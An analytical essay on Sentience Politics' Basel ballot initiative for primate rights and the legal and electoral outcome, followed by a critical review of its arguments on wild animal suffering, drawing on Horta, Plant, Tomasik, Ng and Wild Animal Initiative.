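The paper's examples from abroad are not encouraging. New Zealand banned harmful experiments on great apes in 1999, but a Green Party bill to ban killing them as well failed in 2015. In Spain, a parliamentary committee backed rights for great apes in 2008, but nothing followed. The authors also write that a New York judge implicitly recognised chimpanzees' rights in April 2015, but the judge removed the crucial words from the order a day later and ruled against the chimpanzees in July.

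### The critique from Zurich

Renninger and Buch published the most detailed criticism of the paper in September 2018. They had an institutional interest in the subject, though this does not make their arguments wrong. Buch is a professor of laboratory animal science at the University of Zurich, one of the two institutions whose monkey experiments the Federal Supreme Court had stopped. The university's institute for laboratory animal science hosts the text on its website, but the text does not list their affiliations.

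Renninger and Buch first object that the initiative replaces speciesism with "primatism", a preference for primates over other sentient animals. This describes the clause fairly, and it is awkward for an antispeciesist organisation. Their long list of differences between humans and chimpanzees, from genes to cathedrals, is weaker support for the objection. Fasel and colleagues had already argued that such differences have no bearing on an interest in avoiding pain. Renninger and Buch also misread the paper as attributing souls, humour and free will to primates. It lists these as traits that others have used to set humans apart.

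They then defend the existing law. It covers all vertebrates, every experiment needs a permit, and animal protection groups sit on the commissions that assess applications. Of the 198 primates used in Swiss experiments in 2016, 108 were only observed, 69 suffered a slight burden, 21 a moderate one and none a severe one. These figures are a useful corrective to the campaign's talk of "horrible conditions", but they don't resolve the objection of principle, which is that the law lets human interests prevail. Renninger and Buch agree that it does and think it should.

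The critics' most serious charge is that Sentience Politics hid its aims from voters. They argue that the organisation wanted a legally enforced vegan way of life and chose primates as a harmless-looking first step. They point out that the clause omits the right to freedom, which the older Great Ape Project had demanded, and so avoids a quarrel with Basel's popular zoo. They quote the phrase "foot in the door" from the organisation's blog and write that the paper contains no hint of any wider goal.

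That last claim is wrong, because the paper says in two of its replies that other animals may need rights. Sentience Politics had also explained its strategy on its website and to donors. Still, the paper never mentions that a right to life for pigs and cows would mean a plant-based diet, so a Basel voter who read only the paper could easily miss how far-reaching the organisation's goals were. Sentience Politics does not seem to have published a reply.

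### Parliament and the courts

The initiative qualified in September 2017 with 3,080 valid signatures, just above the minimum. The cantonal government wanted it declared invalid, arguing that animals have no legal personality under federal law and so cannot hold rights. In January 2018 the cantonal parliament agreed by 75 votes to 1, with 22 abstentions.

Three voters appealed, and the canton's constitutional court ruled in their favour on 15 January 2019. According to Glaser and Lehner, the court reasoned that the federal Civil Code governs relations between private parties and leaves cantons free to create rights in their own public law. Cantons may also go further than the federal constitution, even by giving rights to animals. But federal law fully regulates how private owners treat animals, so a cantonal right can restrict only the canton's own conduct.

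Six members of parliament, acting as private citizens, took the case to the Federal Supreme Court, which dismissed their appeal on 16 September 2020. In its press release, *Baselstädtische Initiative "Grundrechte für Primaten" ist gültig* (Bundesgericht, 2020), the court explained that an initiative is valid if its text has a lawful meaning. It also criticised the campaign for giving the impression that a yes vote would immediately improve the protection of primates in the canton. Glaser (2021) reports in *BGer 1C_105/2019* that the judges, in their judgment, called the reasons given on the signature sheets partly questionable and misleading.

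Fasel and colleagues had presented the clause as a fundamental right because cantons have little power over animal protection. This legal strategy succeeded, but it greatly limited the clause's practical effect, because fundamental rights mainly restrict the state, which had no primates.

Glaser and Lehner thought the clause could have somewhat more effect. The cantonal veterinary office licenses experiments by private companies, and as a public authority it might have to give primates' lives more weight. The Federal Supreme Court left open whether the clause could have such indirect effects. By then few private experiments on primates remained to be licensed, since Novartis had closed its primate facility at the end of 2016 and Roche at the end of 2018.

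### The vote and what followed

The government advised voters to reject the initiative. It doubted that the clause would have more than symbolic value and worried that the zoo might be unable to put down a sick animal. Tier im Recht, a Swiss foundation for animal law, backed the initiative in *TIR supports the people's initiative "Basic Rights for Primates"* (2022), hoping that it would encourage the protection of animal dignity.

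On 13 February 2022, 25.3 percent voted for the initiative. The 2016 appeal had given it a decent chance of passing and called a yes vote of more than 35 percent "foreseeable" even if it failed. That lower forecast was still about ten points too high. The appeal relied partly on online polls with 62 and 84 percent in favour, which it notes were not representative.

The result also counts against the idea that primate rights would be easier to win than changes to food. In the same canton, 33 percent had voted for more plant-based canteen meals in 2018, and seven months after the primate vote, Basel-Stadt was the only canton with a majority for the national ban on factory farming. Voters may have been less willing to grant animals rights than to change what people eat.

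The hope for public debate came closer to being met. The federal ruling made the front pages of major Swiss newspapers, though nobody seems to have measured whether it changed readers' views on speciesism. The campaign also produced a legal result that still stands despite the defeat. Blattner and Fasel, who helped to draft the initiative and advised its supporters in court, emphasise the constitutional court's statement that cantons may extend rights "beyond the anthropological barrier". Glaser agrees that rights for other animals are now possible in principle.

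He expected initiatives in other cantons if Basel voted yes. Basel voted no, and no other canton seems to have launched one since. The Spanish plans for great apes have no visible connection to Basel.

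## The texts on wild animal suffering

The primate initiative was about harm that people do to animals. In its texts on wild animals, Sentience Politics argued that such harm is the smaller part of the problem, because far more animals suffer from hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predators. It asked readers to take this suffering seriously and to support research on it.

### Two versions of one article

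Sentience Politics' main text on wild animal suffering exists in two versions, both of which first appeared on its website. The Effective Altruism Foundation republished the shorter one, *The Relevance of Wild Animal Suffering*, in 2017. The article existed by June 2016, when Foundational Research Institute's *Research Plans 2016* linked to it. The Center for Reducing Suffering later republished the longer version, in which Sentience Politics added estimates of animal numbers and softened some claims.

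Neither version names an author, but Tobias Baumann, who co-wrote the primate and cultured meat papers, is the likely author, at least of the longer one. The longer version opens with almost the same sentences as a 2016 mission statement, which a reading list on the EA Forum, compiled by Wild Animal Welfare Project Discussion, credits to Baumann. An online bibliography also lists the longer version as Baumann (2020), *The Relevance of Wild Animal Suffering*, though 2020 is probably the year it was republished.

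Oscar Horta, a philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela and co-founder of Animal Ethics, played a smaller part. He spoke at the organisation's 2016 conference, according to Sentience Conference's *Wild Animal Suffering and Intervention in Nature*, but does not seem to have written a paper for it. Both versions of the article recommend a paper he published in 2010, which contains the biology they leave out.

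### From equal suffering to a research programme

Sentience Politics starts from the golden rule. A starving person would want help whether people or a drought had caused the famine. The same is true of an animal, so its suffering matters equally on a farm and in a forest.

The longer version estimates that for every human there are at least 10 farmed animals, 1,000 to 100,000 wild vertebrates, and 100 million to a billion "bugs", which include insects, spiders and earthworms. Even on the lower estimate, bugs suffer more in total than farmed animals if the average bug suffers more than one ten-millionth as much as the average farmed animal. Without the bugs, wild animals suffer more in total if the average wild vertebrate suffers more than a hundredth to a ten-thousandth as much as the average farmed animal, depending on the population estimate, which is still easy to believe.

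Hardly anyone was working on wild animal suffering. In June 2016 the Foundational Research Institute described its programme as the most advanced in the world. The programme consisted of the writer Brian Tomasik and up to three planned full-time posts, and it needed $180,000 for two years.

Tractability was the last of the three criteria by which Sentience Politics chose its causes. The organisation admits that nobody had seriously tried to reduce wild animal suffering, so nobody could say how solvable the problem was. In the shorter version, it nevertheless concludes that the problem should be a top priority. This doesn't follow, because spending money on a problem that cannot be solved achieves nothing, even if the problem is huge and neglected. The longer version is more careful and gives priority to research, which people clearly can do.

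The research would belong to welfare biology, the study of the welfare of living things, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in 1995. Sentience Politics wanted scientists to find out how wild animals fare, then run small trials for a long time, and only then consider large interventions. Meanwhile, it wanted advocates to spread concern for wild animals so that later generations, with better technology, would want to help them. The longer version adds a warning that people without this concern might take wildlife to other planets and multiply the suffering.

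### Horta's population argument

Most wild animals are small, and most die very young. Horta (2010) argues in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* that the large adult mammals people usually picture, such as elephants or gazelles, are untypical.

Horta distinguishes two strategies of reproduction. Some species have few young and look after them well, which biologists call K-selection. Others, including most fish, amphibians and invertebrates, have very many young and invest little in each, which biologists call r-selection. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs and an American lobster about 8,500. The names come from Verhulst's equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), in which N is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the largest number the environment can support. Horta loosely treats r as the number of offspring and K as a guide to how many survive,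 but his argument doesn't depend on the equation. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. The others die before they can breed, mostly from hunger or predation, and Horta concludes that their lives contain little except suffering.

The suffering of young that die early can outweigh the happiness of the survivors. In an invented example, a pair has 1,000 young. Two survive and have good lives, worth +100 each, and 998 die early, at −1 each. The total is 200 − 998 = −798. But if each early death counts only −0.1, the total is 200 − 99.8 = +100.2. The total is also +100.2 if each death counts −1 but only one in ten of the young is sentient when it dies. Biology establishes the number of deaths but not how bad each one is, and the sign of the total depends on both.

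The example also leaves out any enjoyment the young have before they die. Some live for a while, and for young plant-eating insects, a predator's attack lasts an estimated 1 percent of the lifespan at most.

Horta considers the objections that simple animals may not be sentient and that short lives leave little time for suffering. He replies with a calculation about Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes a million adult cod that lay two million eggs each, a one in ten chance that an egg becomes a young fish, a one in ten chance that the young fish is sentient, and ten seconds of suffering before it dies. Each spawning then produces 200 billion seconds of expected suffering, or about 6,338 years.

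Only females lay eggs, so the figure should be about half as large. More importantly, Horta leaves out the adults. A million adult cod together live a million years every year. Even if the chance that they are sentient is only one in ten, that gives 100,000 expected years of adult experience, about 16 times as much as the suffering of the young. Horta chose cautious numbers, and longer deaths or more hatchlings could reverse the ratio. As it stands, the calculation shows that cod probably suffer a great deal, but not that they suffer more than they enjoy.

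### Whether suffering outweighs happiness

Michael Plant thinks nobody can know whether suffering outweighs happiness in the wild. His paper *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* (2016) appeared in the same year as the Sentience Politics article and replies to Tomasik's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015). Both versions of the article recommend the original 2009 version of Tomasik's essay. Tomasik describes lions eating a zebra alive, and Plant compares the six minutes this takes with a lifespan of 25 years. For those minutes to outweigh an otherwise pleasant life, each would have to be about 2.2 million times as bad as an average minute is good.

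Tomasik answered on his website, Reducing Suffering, that zebras in the wild live only about nine years on average. That still requires a factor of nearly 800,000, which he accepts without hesitation because he thinks a minute of being eaten alive is worse than millions of minutes of mild happiness are good. He adds that there is no neutral standpoint from which to settle the matter. Plant replied that in that case Tomasik cannot present net suffering as a fact about nature, which seems right. Tomasik himself says that his certainty comes from the extra weight he gives to suffering, and people who weigh pleasure and pain equally have no reason to share that certainty.

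The calculation about zebras doesn't affect Horta's argument, which is about animals that die young. Plant objects to that argument separately, because he thinks advocates win sympathy with zebras and then extend it to fruit flies, which may feel nothing. He also suspects that animals with thousands of offspring feel less, since enough of them survive "on autopilot". Tomasik agrees that such animals are generally less sentient, but points out that even mosquito larvae learn to adjust their behaviour to the level of threat, and that most people consider fish sentient.

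In 1995 Ng seemed to have proved mathematically that suffering predominates. His model assumes that feelings use up an animal's resources. Enjoyment rewards animals that reproduce, suffering punishes those that fail, and natural selection favours a large difference between the two for few resources. Let E be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds and S the suffering of one that fails, with n failures for every success. If producing E takes an amount a of resources and producing S takes an amount b, selection makes E + S as large as possible for a given total a + nb. At the maximum, nE′(a) = S′(b). A small increase in b must therefore add n times as much feeling as the same increase in a, because n animals need the extra resources. Ng assumed that each additional unit of resources produces less feeling than the last, and inferred that total suffering, nS, is greater than E.

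Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the last step. The outcome depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Take nine failures for every success:

| Feeling grows with | Suffering per failure, compared with the enjoyment of a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the cube root of its cost | 1/3 | Total suffering is 3 times total enjoyment |
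| the square root of its cost | 1/9 | The totals are equal |
| the three-quarter power of its cost | 1/729 | Total enjoyment is 81 times total suffering |

Nobody knows which curve is right, so the model no longer supports either answer. It does give a reason to doubt the −1 in the invented example. When failure is common, selection limits the suffering each failure involves, so each early death may be less bad than people imagine.

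In a summary on the EA Forum, Groff wrote that many authors had relied on the faulty proof, often through other works that cited it. Tomasik commented that he had never given the proof much weight and that most of the disagreement is about values. Both versions of the Sentience Politics article list Ng's paper as further reading but do not use its model.

Most of the article's purposes don't require the claim that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. Curing a painful disease is good even if the animals are happy on balance. Plant makes the same point and says the balance matters only to people who want to destroy habitats, as Tomasik is prepared to do. Horta thinks it matters more widely, because if wild animals were mostly happy, that would be a reason to conserve nature and to be more cautious about changing it. Sentience Politics doesn't propose destroying habitats, but both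 versions of the article call inaction a "certain catastrophe", which nobody has shown it to be.

### Would intervention help?

Some critics accept that wild animals suffer badly but doubt that people can do much about it. Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), argue that ecosystems are so complex that we have no reason to expect a large intervention to reduce suffering rather than increase it. They discuss two proposals based on gene editing, and want models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystem functioning and animal welfare before anyone tries such things. Sentience Politics also recommended research first, but it expected the research to make large interventions possible, while Delon and Purves show how much the research would have to achieve.

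Sentience Politics replies to such worries by pointing to motives. It argues that people have damaged nature because they were pursuing their own interests, and that "there is no bad track record for altruistic intervention". The longer version changes this to "hardly a track record at all" and lists small interventions that already exist, including vaccines, contraceptives and wildlife crossings.

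The second wording is better, but it still leaves out a lot. Wildlife rescue is common. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) cites an Australian study in which volunteers who rescued marsupials spent an average of 31.6 hours a week and 5,300 Australian dollars a year on the animals. Feeding wild animals in winter, which Horta recommends, is also common, and it has sometimes done harm. In Britain, a parasite that spreads at garden feeders has killed large numbers of greenfinches since 2006.

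The appeal to motives is weak because an intervention's effects on an ecosystem don't depend on why people carry it out. Switzerland began to vaccinate foxes against rabies in 1978, mainly to protect people and domestic animals, and has been free of the disease since 1999. The vaccinations spared foxes a terrible death and increased their number, which is good or bad depending on how foxes live and what happens to their prey. Vaccinating them for their own sake would have had the same effects, though someone might then have measured them.

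The conflict with conservation is more basic. Conservationists protect species, ecosystems and natural processes, and Sandler and Palmer point out that predation, hunger and competition are essential to those processes. Anyone who managed land for the welfare of individual animals would have to ask whether creating nature reserves and reintroducing species do more harm than good. Some philosophers go much further than Sentience Politics did and consider genetically altering predators to eat plants. Sandler and Palmer take no side, but they report the criticism that an ecosystem redesigned like this would resemble a large zoo.

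The texts also describe an awkward implication. If wild animals live badly, if nobody can improve their lives and if welfare comes before everything else, the fewer wild animals, the better. The large decline in wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would then seem good. Advocates can avoid this conclusion by giving up any of the three assumptions. The first is unproven, and many environmental ethicists reject the last because they also value biodiversity for its own sake.

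Horta calls such environmental values speciesist when they override animals' interests, because hardly anyone would let people starve to preserve a landscape. This is a fair challenge to anyone who would leave a curable disease untreated only because it is natural. But people can value biodiversity and still help animals in many cases, and they can fear that a large intervention would go wrong without having a low opinion of animals.

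### Ng's advice to wait

In 2016 Ng advised advocates to postpone the campaign for wild animals and concentrate first on farm animals, whose suffering people cause and can more easily reduce. Horta (2016), in *Changing attitudes towards animals in the wild and speciesism*, replied that advocates should start spreading concern for wild animals at once. They could do this by informing people about life in the wild and by criticising speciesism, which would also help farm animals. Ng answered his critics that his proposal was a short-term strategy and that he did not consider wild animals unimportant.

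Horta assumes in his reply that concern for one group of animals carries over to the other. The Foundational Research Institute wasn't sure of this. It planned a survey for 2016 on whether vegans and vegetarians were more willing than others to help wild animals, or less willing because many of them are environmentalists who want to leave nature alone. Horta himself had written in 2010 that many vegans still hold speciesist views. Without evidence, Ng's order of priorities was at least the safer choice for a group with little money. Sentience Politics in effect followed it, since its ballot campaigns were about food, primates and farm animals, never wildlife.

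### The research project and its successor

The wild animal suffering research project began in 2016 under EAF and belonged to Sentience Politics for about a year, according to the EA Forum's entry *Wild Animal Initiative*. In June 2017, when the organisation was being divided, the project launched under its own name, Wild-Animal Suffering Research. *Introducing the Wild-Animal Suffering Research Project* (Eskander, 2017) presented it the following month. Persis Eskander and Ozy Brennan soon hired Georgia Ray, who writes Eukaryote Writes Blog and had already researched wild animal numbers for Sentience Politics. All three worked part-time on a $30,000 grant.

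In its review of 2017, Wild-Animal Suffering Research lists five papers. Two examine lethal methods of controlling vertebrate and invertebrate populations respectively, and a third assesses the effects of euthanising elderly elephants. Brennan's *"Fit and Happy"* reviews ways of measuring the welfare of wild animals, and Ray's *Parasite Load and Disease in Wild Animals* examines how many parasites they carry and what harm these do. Another paper by Ray, on the number of wild animals, found that scientists had counted species much more often than individuals. The team was frank about how little it knew, titling one blog post *We Have No Idea If There Are Cost-Effective Interventions Into Wild-Animal Suffering*.

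In 2019 the project merged with another small group, Utility Farm, to form Wild Animal Initiative. The founding announcement, *Announcing Wild Animal Initiative*, described plans to study insecticides that kill less painfully and to fund young academics who would establish welfare biology at universities. The new organisation also discussed the error in Ng's proof in *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature* (2019). Animal Charity Evaluators gave the organisation its highest rating. In 80,000 Hours' *Animals in the wild often suffer a great deal*, Eskander still thought that people knew far too little to interfere with ecosystems. But people could already kill wild-caught fish quickly instead of letting them suffocate for hours.

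The welfare of wild animals remains difficult to measure. Researchers can test for stress hormones and use computers to analyse recordings of animals' calls and movements. These methods mostly show how aroused an animal is, not whether it feels good or bad, and they work best for mammals. Few scientists study wild animal welfare. From 2013 to 2022, only 6 percent of the welfare studies in a sample of three animal welfare journals dealt with wild animals. Settling the dispute between Plant and Tomasik would require adding up the welfare of all the species in a habitat, which nobody can yet do.

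The practical proposals are still modest. Sandler and Palmer name vaccination, fertility control and help for animals in extreme weather. Wild Animal Initiative considers contraception promising because fewer births could mean less competition for food and shelter, but says the method needs more research. Supporters have begun to lose patience. A post on the EA Forum, *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?*, asks whether donors can expect a first real intervention this decade.
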